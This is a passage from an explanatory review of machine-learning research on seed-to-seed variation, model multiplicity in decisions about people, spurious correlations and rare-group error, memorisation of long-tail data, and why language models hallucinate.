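The evidence from skin photographs is weaker. Ten copies of a skin-condition classifier varied more in accuracy on some skin types than overall. To see whether small samples could explain this, D'Amour and colleagues shuffled the skin-type labels among the test photographs and measured the spread again. The observed spread was unusually large for only one of the four skin types they report (p = 0.03); for the others, p was between 0.29 and 0.54. If skin type made no difference and the four tests were independent, at least one p-value would be 0.03 or lower about 11% of the time. D'Amour and colleagues call the result exploratory, and it is too weak to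 establish that the seed affects accuracy more on some skin types than on others.

Choices other than the seed can have similar effects. Genetic risk scores add up the contributions of many DNA variants. Neighbouring variants are strongly correlated, so researchers usually keep just one from each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for predicting pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. All the scores were about equally accurate for British participants in UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their accuracy varied far more for participants the researchers classed as non-British. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 means the scores rank in the same order in both groups and 0 means the rankings are unrelated.

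A low correlation is partly expected, because models that perform almost equally well in one population give little basis for ranking them in another. Accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy elsewhere often rise together across models of different designs, which differ more. But a developer choosing among these 1,000 models has only small differences to go on. The standard method of picking representatives did slightly better than random choice on British participants and no better on the others.

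Equally accurate language models can differ in how much they rely on gender stereotypes. D'Amour and colleagues trained BERT from scratch five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The 100 resulting models performed almost equally well on the test set, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human judgements. The researchers then had each model compare "a doctor is walking" with "a woman is walking" and with "a man is walking", and repeated this for other professions. A model that ignores gender should give both pairs the same similarity score on average. The gap between the two scores correlated with the share of women in each profession, and this correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 depending on the random seeds.

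The same models, fine-tuned to identify whom a pronoun refers to, had test accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%, but the correlation with employment figures ranged from 0.26 to 0.51. The sentences contained enough information to determine the right person without relying on a stereotype.

### Two grammatical rules from the same data

A standard deviation can hide a split in which some copies of a model learn one rule and the rest learn another. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) found such a split in small language models that learned to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit all the training questions. The grammatical rule moves the auxiliary verb of the main clause, and the word-order rule moves whichever auxiliary comes first.

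The rules give different answers for a sentence like "The unicorn that can sing does move". The grammatical rule produces "Does the unicorn that can sing move?", and the word-order rule produces "Can the unicorn that sing does move?" On a test of such sentences, a model that follows the grammatical rule scores 100% and one that follows the word-order rule scores 0%.

Zhao and colleagues trained 80 copies in each setting. The training questions never distinguished the two rules, but other training sentences with a clause embedded in the middle indirectly favoured the grammatical rule. When these sentences reached 10% of the mix, the average test score jumped from near 0% to about 80%. Some copies scored 0% while others scored between 80% and 100%, so the average did not reflect gradual improvement in a typical model. Raising the share of these sentences made the grammatical rule more likely,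 but even at 100% some copies learned the word-order rule.

Copies of the larger model varied more. With 90% helpful sentences, the scores of copies with three layers formed a single cluster around 70%, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that these copies were too small to learn either rule properly. Most copies with six layers scored 100%, but some scored 0%.

Models trained on addition split in a similar way. Zhao and colleagues trained 200 copies of each model size on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The shallowest models all failed. At three layers, only some copies succeeded, and adding more layers gradually raised the share that did. If a researcher trains only one model at each size, this gradual rise can look like a sudden new ability.

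Training a large language model from scratch 80 times would be very expensive. Zhao and colleagues instead took Qwen2.5, a family of openly available models, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then continued training on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, with 80 runs for each mixture. With 10% questions, the runs of the model with 0.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) split into two groups. One group scored near 0% because its models didn't answer in the required format. The other scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing.

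When questions made up more than 20% of the mix, all 80 copies scored around 25% or above. Copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached this level with only 10% questions, though their scores also split when questions were scarcer. The larger model's copies were therefore more alike, the opposite of the result for grammar. But the Qwen experiment is weaker evidence about wrong rules, because the copies that scored near 0% had failed to learn an answer format rather than learned a rival rule, and because resetting two layers only imitates a new training run.

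Splits of this kind may be uncommon. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested small language models on more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical phenomenon and training set-up, with three seeds for each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and nine in ten gaps were no larger than 0.16. But three seeds can easily miss a less common outcome. If one seed in ten led to a different rule, a test of three seeds would miss it 73% of the time.

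### Why copies agree less about rare words

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far apart two copies' probabilities are with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

Σ p(s) ln(p(s)/q(s)),

where p and q are the probabilities that the two copies give to token s. The result is zero if the copies agree completely. If only two tokens are possible and one copy gives them 90% and 10% while the other gives each 50%, it is 0.37.

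One study compared five copies of each of several Pythia models, with 14 million to 410 million parameters, at many points in training. At first, every copy treats all tokens as about equally likely. By step 256, the copies have learned how common each token is, and their predictions become very similar. Each copy then starts to use the surrounding words in its own way, and their predictions grow less similar until about step 2,000, even as every copy gets better at predicting text. After that, the predictions of the larger models' copies slowly become more similar again.

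This divergence mostly affects rare words. Copies agreed less about them at the end of training than before it began, although untrained copies agree only because none of them has learned anything. Still, training brought the copies closer together on common words and not on rare ones. A plausible reason is that training gives every copy many examples of a common word in different contexts, which correct its predictions, but few examples of a rare word. Copies also disagreed more about nouns, verbs and adjectives than about words such as "the" and "of".

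Copies of the larger models converged again faster in their predictions, while copies of the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started. Fehlauer and colleagues tested the models on only 4,662 tokens of English text, and their largest model is tiny by current standards. They also measured only agreement, so their results can't show whether the predictions that larger models converge on are correct.

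### Decisions about people

When an institution uses a model to help decide what happens to someone, the outcome can depend on which of several equally accurate models it happened to choose. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, examined how often this would happen in Catalonia, where prisons have used a scoring system since 2009 to estimate whether people will reoffend. They used records of about 17,500 releases to build 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups, and applied all 78 to 1,881 people released in 2019.

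Two randomly chosen models gave the same prediction for 91% of people. All 78 models agreed for nearly 70% of people. For the other 30% or so, around 560 people, the prediction depended on which model was used. Most of these people had scores close to the threshold between the two predictions.

Two random models agreed 91% of the time, far above the minimum possible at their accuracy. Suppose each of the 78 models is wrong about 35% of people, roughly the rate for similar models in this test. Disagreement is greatest when the errors are spread evenly, so that 27 or 28 models are wrong about each person. If r models are wrong about someone, r(78 − r) pairs disagree about that person, so two random models would then agree only 54% of the time. The much higher observed agreement means that the models mostly made the same mistakes, even though they gave very different weights to the information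 about each person.

These models were all simple weighted sums, and Singh and Castillo required that signs of rehabilitation never raise a person's risk score. Both restrictions limit how much the models can disagree, so the results may not apply to neural networks. For the contested cases, Singh and Castillo propose using whichever model gives the person the lowest risk score. Compared with single models of the same type, this cut the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged from 43% to 28%, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17% to 31%.

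A different prediction doesn't always lead to a different decision. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), Lee, Alvero and colleagues built two similarly accurate models at a selective US university, using slightly different historical data. Each model sorted applicants into ten bands by predicted chance of admission, and over 70% of applicants fell into different bands under the two models. For each of 19,545 applications, admissions officers saw the band from one model, picked at random. Seeing the more favourable band made no meaningful difference to the admission rate, even when the two bands were far apart.

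The 70% figure somewhat overstates the conflict, because it counts a move to the neighbouring band as a disagreement. The officers also used the scores only as a rough guide and read each application in full. Where a score triggers a decision automatically, no human review would limit the effect of differences between models.

Some researchers want institutions to check whether equally accurate models disagree about a case before acting on a prediction. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that providers of AI systems in the EU tell their customers how much such models disagree about each individual. Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, go further and correct the predictions. They find the two models that disagree most, check which does worse on held-out data where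 the two disagree, and adjust that model's predictions there. Repeated corrections often reduced disagreement to nearly zero while keeping accuracy competitive. But the method relies on disagreement to find errors, so it can't detect a mistake that all the models share.

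## Do larger models make more errors on rare groups?

Making a model larger usually lowers its average error. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that a larger size can raise the error on rare groups at the same time.

The experiments used two image datasets that have since become standard tests, Waterbirds and CelebA. To make Waterbirds, researchers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto pictures of forest or water. A model has to tell water birds from land birds, and the background is the spurious cue. Of the 4,795 training images, 3,498 show a land bird on land and only 56 show a water bird on land. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, and a model has to recognise blond hair. The spurious cue is gender, because only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs show blond men.

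Each combination of label and cue forms a group, so both datasets have four groups. Worst-group error is the highest error rate among them.

In ordinary training every photograph counts equally, so the few photographs of blond men have little influence. Sagawa and colleagues instead divided each photograph's penalty by its group's share of the data, which gives all four groups the same total weight. A photograph of a blond man then counts about 52 times as much as one from the largest group, women without blond hair.

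On CelebA, the narrowest version of a ten-layer image network had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while versions wide enough to fit every training photograph had over 60%. On Waterbirds, the models were linear classifiers trained on features from a fixed, pretrained network after those features had passed through a varying number of random units. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 units. Among models that fitted all the training data, the lowest was 42.4%. On both datasets, average error fell as model size increased.

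Larger models had higher worst-group error only when trained with reweighting. When Sagawa and colleagues trained the same models without it, worst-group error was over 50% on CelebA and about 44% on Waterbirds, regardless of model size. The lowest average errors were 4.6% on CelebA and 4.2% on Waterbirds, both from large models. Reweighting therefore greatly reduced worst-group error in small models but helped large models much less.

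### Memorising the exceptions

A small model can't memorise every photograph. If it relies on gender, it gets most blond men wrong. Reweighting increases the penalty for those mistakes, so training pushes the model towards a rule based on hair. A large model can rely on gender for most photographs and memorise the blond men. Its penalty for the blond men is then close to zero, so multiplying it by 52 changes almost nothing.

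Sagawa and colleagues suggest that, among the rules that fit every photograph, training favours the one that leaves the fewest examples to memorise. That rule is the spurious one only when ordinary cases greatly outnumber exceptions and the spurious cue is less noisy than the core feature.

Their simulation has 3,000 training examples, including 300 exceptions. Each example contains 100 very noisy readings of the core feature and 100 much cleaner readings of the cue. Averaging the readings identifies the cue almost perfectly, but gets the core feature wrong about 16% of the time. A model that relies on the cue therefore has about 300 examples left to memorise, compared with about 476 if it relies on the core feature. A trained model can mix the two rules, so these counts are only a rough guide, but they match the results. The best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, while the error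 of very large models levelled off at around 55%.

The number of examples a model must memorise depends on both conditions. If half the examples were exceptions, a model using the cue would have to memorise 1,500 of them. If the cue were as noisy as the core feature, it would have to memorise about 680. In both cases, the core feature would be the better choice. In the simulations, larger models did have lower worst-group error when the groups were equal in size or the cue was noisy enough. Increasing model size also stopped raising worst-group error when Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with random noise.

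They prove a similar result for linear classifiers that can memorise examples through noise features, as Puli and colleagues' model did. Each memorised example adds to the squared norm of the weights. The total increase grows with the number of exceptions if the classifier relies on the cue, but with the size of the whole dataset if it relies on a noisier core feature. Max-margin training minimises the norm, so it produces a classifier that relies on the cue.

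The theorem applies only when there are at least 2,000 ordinary examples for every exception and the cue is very precise. Under those conditions, worst-group error is at least two-thirds. A reweighted classifier can get below one-quarter on this kind of data if there are no noise features. The theorem shows that the mechanism is possible, but it doesn't cover the real datasets. Waterbirds, for example, has only about 19 ordinary photographs per exception.

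The theorem compares models that can memorise with models that can't, so it also doesn't imply that errors keep rising as models grow. Bombari and Mondelli's analysis gives no reason to expect that widening an already very wide network would make it rely more on the cue. Sagawa and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might prefer the cue for another reason, such as because the correct rule, though accurate, is complex.

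### Discarding data instead of reweighting it

If large models use the cue because exceptions are rare, removing ordinary examples should help. Sagawa and colleagues randomly discarded photographs from the three larger groups until all four were the same size. On CelebA this left about 5,500 photographs, or 3.4% of the data. A model that relied on gender would now have to memorise half of these photographs.

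A large network trained on this small set had a worst-group error of 15.1%, compared with 25.6% for the best small network trained on all the data with reweighting. Their average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. On the balanced data, making models larger lowered both average and worst-group error.

The gain comes with a higher average error of 11.1%, more than twice the 4.6% that ordinary training reached on the full dataset. The method also requires someone to record the cue for every training photograph.

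Reweighting works better on large models when strong regularisation stops them from fitting every training example. With this regularisation, larger models had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds over the sizes tested, although a small model was still best on CelebA. Much of the harm therefore comes from fitting every training example, which a large model doesn't have to do.

### Studies that found no harm

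Developers often don't know which groups their data contain, so they can't reweight those groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues therefore studied ordinary training without reweighting in *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021). They varied the depth and width of several image networks and of the language model BERT, and tested them on Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, the sentence-comparison task in which negation is the cue. Larger models did no worse than smaller ones on the worst group, and some did better.

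The improvements came from pretrained networks, which had already learned from another dataset. On Waterbirds, a pretrained network with 152 layers had a worst-group error about 18% lower than one with 18 layers. Larger pretrained models also did better on MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. For networks trained from scratch, size made little difference on any task.

These models had plenty of room to improve. In Pham and colleagues' comparison, ordinary training gave 39.5% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 84.6% for a method that uses group labels to minimise the worst group's training loss. A flat trend at such a high error rate is not evidence that large models are safe for rare groups.

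In *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?*, Maity, Roy and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion mathematically. They analysed random features models that predict a number for members of two groups, where each group follows a different linear rule. Once the model was large enough to fit all the training data, adding units reduced the minority group's error or left it unchanged.

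This problem has no spurious cue, though. Both groups have the same distribution of inputs, so nothing in an input reveals which rule applies. Suppose 80% of examples follow one rule and 20% follow its exact opposite. The predictor with the lowest average squared error outputs 0.6 times the majority's answer. Leaving aside random noise, its squared error on the minority is 2.56 times that of a model that always answers zero. The analysis concerns how model size affects a compromise between conflicting rules, and has little bearing on whether a larger model will learn a spurious cue.

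Even within this framework, the result depends on the type of model. Maity and colleagues found that enlarging an ordinary linear regression model could increase the minority's error when the data contained little noise. In their classification simulations, larger models did better on the minority if the two groups' rules were broadly similar and worse if the rules conflicted. *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification* (2024) adds that the model size at which the minority's error peaks can depend on the number of features per training example. Some gaps between groups also persist as models grow.

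*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained over 10,000 models on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records. Of the pretrained-model properties it compared, the pretraining data had the most consistent effect. Worst-group accuracy rose when ImageNet was replaced with the larger ImageNet-21K, and rose again with the still larger SWAG. Changing the type of image network gave mixed results, and on text the basic version of BERT was competitive with other designs. The larger pretraining sets were also more diverse, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of size from that of diversity.

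### Why the studies disagree

Sagawa et al. and Pham et al. both find that ordinary training gives high worst-group error and that larger models don't make this worse. Larger models have higher worst-group error than small ones when reweighting helps the small models but the large ones lose that benefit by memorising training examples.

The studies also enlarged their models in different ways. In their Waterbirds experiment, Sagawa and colleagues kept the same pretrained network and increased only the number of random units. This made memorising easier without improving the features that represented the birds. Pham and colleagues used larger pretrained networks, which had probably learned better features during pretraining. That would explain why size helped pretrained networks but not networks trained from scratch.

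LaBonte, Hill and colleagues (2024), in *The Group Robustness is in the Details*, tested how class balancing changes the effect of model size on worst-group accuracy. Class balancing requires only the ordinary labels. On CelebA, for example, it means using equal numbers of blond and non-blond people, whatever their gender. They trained pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters to convergence on each task. With suitable balancing, larger models had better worst-group accuracy, by up to 12 percentage points among models that fitted all the training data and up to 40 among those that didn't. Without balancing, or with an unsuitable method, larger models had similar or lower worst-group accuracy.

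The best way to balance the classes depends on which class contains the rare group. Discarding non-blond people from CelebA raises blond men's share of the data from 0.9% to 2.9%. On Waterbirds, discarding land birds leaves only about 56 of the 184 land birds on water.

Showing the smaller class more often avoids discarding anything. But on CelebA and on CivilComments, a collection of online comments in which the task is to detect toxic ones, this made worst-group accuracy collapse during long training. LaBonte and colleagues think the models overfitted the few rare examples, which they saw again and again. Stopping training early appeared to reduce the problem. (Their paper describes the harm that Sagawa and colleagues found as a result of ordinary training on unbalanced classes, but it appeared only with reweighting.)

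How researchers choose the final model can also change the result. On six of the datasets in *Change is Hard*, stopping training at the highest overall validation accuracy reduced worst-group accuracy by an average of 15 points, compared with stopping at the best possible moment. Stopping at the highest accuracy on the worse class reduced it by only 1.8 points and required no group labels. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) also found that tuning for average accuracy produced models that relied heavily on the cue and did poorly on minority groups.

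These differences explain most, but not all, of the conflict. On CivilComments, worst-group accuracy fell slightly once balanced models were large enough to fit all the training data, while on Waterbirds and CelebA it kept improving. LaBonte and colleagues don't know why the datasets differ in this way.

### Evidence from large pretrained models

Among pretrained image models, larger versions generally rely less on misleading cues. Among language models, the evidence so far shows no steady trend.

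*From What to How* (2025) tested several sizes of CLIP, a type of model that learns to match images with captions. The models had to tell pictures of an object from distractors, such as pictures that contain only something associated with it. Larger versions consistently did better. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were less vulnerable to such cues, and that pretraining on larger datasets helped. Fine-tuning the pretrained models on ordinary ImageNet removed some of that benefit.

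Models trained on large datasets can still make more errors on rare groups. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) tested a CLIP model trained on 400 million image–caption pairs. On the Waterbirds dataset, the model recognised 88.3% of water birds on water but only 70.1% on land. According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), how well CLIP handles new image sources depends mainly on which data it was trained on, not how much.

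The core feature can also be hard to see, as with the smudged cows. *Corner Cases* (Fatima, Jung and Keuper, 2025) tested pretrained models on images with objects of different sizes, at different positions, on various backgrounds. Most of the models relied heavily on the background when the object was small and far from the centre.

Some models that answer questions about images show a trade-off like the one on CelebA. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on questions that contained misleading cues. Training on more kinds of cue improved the models' performance on new kinds but worsened it on questions without such cues.

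*Chunky Post-Training* (2026) compared versions of the language model Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. All three were trained on the same example conversations, which contained accidental patterns. For instance, answers in Malay and Indonesian tended to be short. Every version picked up the patterns. The smallest did so most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size. The shared data make this a fairly controlled comparison, but the paper measured habits of style, not errors on rare groups.

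*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (2025) fine-tuned Llama models of three sizes on data in which either 10% or 90% of the examples were spurious. The table gives the models' accuracy on one instruction-following task. SFT trains a model to imitate example answers, while DPO and KTO train it on judgements of which answers are good.

| Method and share of spurious examples | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion | 70 billion |
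|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, 10% | 37.4% | 40.4% | 42.4% |
| DPO, 90% | 35.8% | 37.2% | 38.2% |
| KTO, 90% | 45.0% | 33.0% | 41.6% |
| SFT, 90% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 31.4% |

With DPO, the largest model was the most accurate at both levels, but its accuracy also fell the most when spurious examples became common, by 4.2 points compared with 1.6 for the smallest model. With the other two methods, the smallest model did best. On another instruction-following task, with DPO and 10% spurious examples, the smallest model scored 34% and the other two scored under 2%.

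Developers can also increase how much a model reasons before it answers. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Without worked examples, Claude Opus 4 and some other models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. The paper attributes such declines to models focusing less on hours of study and more on less relevant facts, such as sleep and stress. Qwen3-32B improved with longer reasoning.

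### Lukas's case for simpler models

In *Epistemic Compression*, Lukas (2026) argues that developers should use simpler models in fields where the rules change over time, such as medicine and finance. In these fields, extra capacity lets a model learn patterns that soon stop holding. Lukas defines complexity as how many independent numbers it takes to describe a model's behaviour, so a model with billions of parameters can still count as simple if its design limits what it can learn.

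One test used loans from the company LendingClub. Several models learned to predict defaults from about 75,000 loans issued in 2011 and 2012. Lukas then tested them on later loans, scoring how well they ranked borrowers who defaulted above those who didn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). A transformer scored highest on the training period, at 0.720, but fell by 0.039 to 0.681 on loans from 2015 and 2016. A logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of eight features chosen by experts, rose by 0.020 to at least 0.694. In their worst periods, however, the two models scored nearly the same, with 0.671 for the transformer and 0.674 for the logistic regression.

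The other test predicted deaths in intensive care from records of 68,546 stays. It compared a logistic regression on nine features with a neural network that used all the available numerical data.

| Years | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2014 (training period) | 0.733 | 0.954 |
| 2015–2016 | 0.716 | 0.740 |
| 2017–2019 | 0.739 | 0.760 |

The network was still more accurate than the simple model in both later periods. Lukas counts the result as a win for the simple model because its score barely changed, while the network's fell by 0.194. If the network's score of 0.954 came from patients it had trained on, much of that drop would be due to ordinary overfitting rather than changes in medicine. The two models also used different features, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of complexity.

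Lukas also reviewed published results from 15 areas of prediction and reports that a checklist for choosing between simple and complex models correctly indicated the better type in 13. The simple model won in eight of the ten areas with changing rules, but a smaller decline in performance could count as a win even without a better result. On shifted data, the simple model scored better in six of the ten areas, the same in one and worse in three. Lukas describes the review as exploratory and notes that it excludes areas where complex models clearly do better, such as language modelling.

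These comparisons don't test rare groups directly, since they mostly follow whole populations as conditions change. Lukas's practical advice to train a simple model as well, and to adopt the complex one only if it is clearly better on shifted data, is easier to defend than the general theory. The intensive-care network might well meet that standard.

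## Does memorising rare examples help or hurt?

The large CelebA networks failed on blond men because they could memorise the few in the training set instead of learning to recognise hair colour. But some rare cases have no rule to learn, so a model can only guess unless it has memorised a similar example.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation by comparing networks trained with and without a particular example:

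memorisation = P(right answer when trained with the example) − P(right answer when trained without it).

Suppose 98% of networks trained on a photograph of a cow label it correctly, but only 13% do so when the photograph is missing from their training data. Its memorisation score is the difference, 0.85. For a typical cow on grass, the two figures might be 99% and 98%, which gives a score of 0.01. The average score across a training set equals, in expectation, the gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. If networks label every training photograph correctly but only 76% of new ones, the average score is about 0.24.

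### Why a learner should fit examples it has seen once

Feldman argues that the classical advice against fitting outliers fails when a large share of inputs belong to rare kinds, a pattern known as a long tail. In the classical account of overfitting, fitting outliers uses up capacity without helping on other inputs.

In one of Feldman's examples, every kind of input has its own label, which the learner can't work out from the labels of other kinds. In a version with 1,000 training examples and yes/no labels, half of all inputs come from 500 uncommon kinds, each with a probability of one in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 extremely rare kinds, each with a probability of one in a million. On average, about 184 uncommon kinds and 500 extremely rare kinds appear exactly once in the training set.

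The learner can't distinguish which of these 684 one-off examples come from uncommon kinds. If it memorises them all, it will correctly label the 184 uncommon kinds, which make up 18.4% of future inputs. If it guesses instead, it will get half of those inputs wrong, and its average error will rise from 34.2% to 43.4%. The freak kinds account for only 0.025 points of that increase. Nearly three-quarters of the memorised labels are therefore almost useless, but the learner has to memorise them to be sure of including the useful ones.

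Feldman's theorem puts this in general form:

average error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ × (number of one-off examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ is the expected probability of a kind that has appeared exactly once. In the example, τ is about 0.00027. Feldman also works out a more realistic case with 50,000 kinds and 50,000 examples, where the second most common kind is half as likely as the most common, the third a third as likely, and so on. About 17% of the examples are then one-offs. With ten possible labels, a learner that doesn't fit them has an error about 7 points above the best achievable, which is about 15%.

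The argument depends on there being kinds of example with a probability of around one in n, where n is the number of training examples. Much rarer kinds are unlikely to come up again, and much more common ones appear several times in the training data. Feldman proves that if no kinds fall between these extremes, ignoring one-off examples adds almost nothing to the model's error.

The same reasoning applies when some labels are wrong. It is still best to fit a one-off example if its label is more likely to be right than any other label. But fitting a mislabelled photograph of a common kind can do harm, and other photographs of that kind reveal the mistake.

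Two further assumptions matter for real networks. Memorising one member of a kind has to make the network more likely to get other members right, and the labels must be hard to predict from the rest of the data. If one feature determines the label of every kind, a learner that finds this rule doesn't need to memorise anything.

### Tests on images and text

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested the theory on image networks. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, giving each network a random 70% of the training data. Removing one photograph at a time would have taken millions of training runs. For any training photograph, about 2,800 networks had seen it and 1,200 hadn't. Comparing the two groups' accuracy on that photograph gives its memorisation score, and comparing their accuracy on a test photograph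 shows how much the training photograph affects it. Feldman and Zhang also trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet.

About 32% of ImageNet's training photographs had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by 2.6 points. The difference is small, but the memorised photographs included mislabelled and ambiguous ones, which should help accuracy less than average according to the classical account.

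The theory also predicts that a single memorised example can determine whether a network gets a similar test case right. In CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training photograph raised accuracy on a test photograph of the same class by at least 15 points. These pairs involved 888 test photographs, or 8.9% of the test set, and 774 of these photographs depended this strongly on only one training photograph.

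When Feldman and Zhang removed the training photographs in these pairs and retrained, accuracy on the 888 test photographs fell from 72.1% to 45.4%. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. Almost all of that loss came from the 888, so memorising the removed photographs had helped with little besides their counterparts in the test set.

The effect was smaller on other datasets. Such pairs involved 2.9% of ImageNet's test photographs and 0.3% of the MNIST handwritten digits, which vary much less. Some of the benefit comes from how people collected the data. In pairs with an influence above 40 points, the photographs were almost always near-duplicates or from the same series of shots. But more than 80% of the pairs had a weaker influence, and in most of these the subjects looked similar but the photographs weren't from the same series.

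Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, found a similar pattern in a small language model on three text-classification tasks. Removing the most memorised examples reduced test accuracy more than removing random ones. In film reviews, the most memorised sentences were atypical. In the most memorised negative sentences, 36% of phrases were positive, compared with 23% in negative sentences overall. One such sentence praised a film's "tremendous promise" before criticising its clichés. The parts of an example that needed the most memorising tended to be those that usually go with the opposite label. An exception to a spurious cue also contains something that usually goes with the opposite label, so a high memorisation score alone doesn't show whether the memorising is useful.

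### Combining rare features

Memorised examples can also help with inputs that don't closely resemble any of them. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model whose output is the sum of the values of the features present. Suppose a training example has the label 12 and contains one rare feature plus common features worth 7 in total. If the model has already learned the values of the common features, the rare feature must be worth 5. If another example shows that a different rare feature is worth 3, the model can predict that the two together add 8, even though no training example contained both.

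Zhou and colleagues prove that the smallest-norm solution learns most rare features in this way if their frequencies fall off quickly enough, because most examples then contain at most one rare feature. If two rare features always appeared together, the data would determine the sum of their values but not each value. When the labels contain random noise with variance σ², the memorised values contain errors, and combining t features that each appeared once adds an expected squared error of at most about σ²t.

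Zhou and colleagues also trained networks to add up three handwritten digits, where 9 was the rarest digit. A network that processed each digit separately before combining the results could handle combinations it had never seen. A network that processed all three images together did much worse. They then added handwritten characters that each appeared only once in training. The network with separate processing could handle two of these characters together if it had memorised the training data, but did much worse when a strong penalty on large weights prevented memorisation. The task suits this design because each digit's contribution to the sum never depends on the other digits.

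### Facts that appear once in training

Some facts, such as a person's birthday, follow no pattern. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) used such facts to derive a minimum rate at which language models produce plausible falsehoods, or "hallucinations". *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) extended the result to models that receive questions and can answer "I don't know". Both results concern pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text.

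The derivation uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. The probability that the next item will be new is roughly the share of the sample made up of items seen once. In the case with 1,000 training examples, items seen once made up 68% of the sample, and kinds that never appeared in it make up 68% of future inputs.

Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in a model's training text are about people whose birthdays appear there only once. Then about 20% of new birthday statements from the same source will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. If the model states birthdays as often as its training text does, it will have to guess these, and with 365 possible dates it will almost always be wrong.

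The theorem says that, with at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of training examples that are one-off facts, E is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, and N is the number of training examples. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration by comparing the probability the model gives to its more likely answers with how often those answers occur in the training distribution. Ordinary pretraining pushes δ towards zero. For birthdays, with s = 20%, E = 364, N = 100 million and δ = 0, the minimum error rate is 18.0%.

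These unavoidable errors concern facts the model has never seen. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data is only an indication of how many are missing from it. A model that remembered every birthday it had seen and guessed the rest would make close to the minimum number of errors, while one that failed to memorise the birthdays that appeared only once would make more.

In the controlled simulations in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025), the hallucination rate rose roughly in line with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to about 6% of the training examples made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucination rate.

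The theorem assumes that the training text contains no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that questions come from the same distribution as in training. Kalai and colleagues expect error rates to be higher when these assumptions fail. The theorem also makes a more restrictive assumption, that each correct answer is random and independent of the others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) explains that Kalai and Vempala separate such arbitrary facts from systematic ones, which follow from underlying rules. For example, a model that has learned to add can correctly answer a sum it has never seen.

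Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under the original framework's main assumptions, a model almost certainly hallucinates if it gives any probability to statements outside its training data, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone can't prevent this. They therefore argue that calibration isn't the basic cause of hallucination. But one of those assumptions is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, given the training data. This is reasonable for birthdays, but it excludes any learner that can use a rule to tell true new statements from false ones.

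Another objection is that a model doesn't have to guess. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues say in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the 2026 paper, that hallucinations are inevitable only for pretrained models. A program that looked up answers in a database and replied "I don't know" when it found none would never hallucinate.

In the 2026 paper, Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro answer 4,326 factual questions, then had it abstain whenever two of its answers disagreed. Abstaining reduced wrong answers from about 28% to 9% of questions and correct answers from 71% to 61%. Most benchmarks count "I don't know" as an error, so they would rank the version that abstains lower. Kalai and colleagues argue that this encourages developers to keep models that guess.

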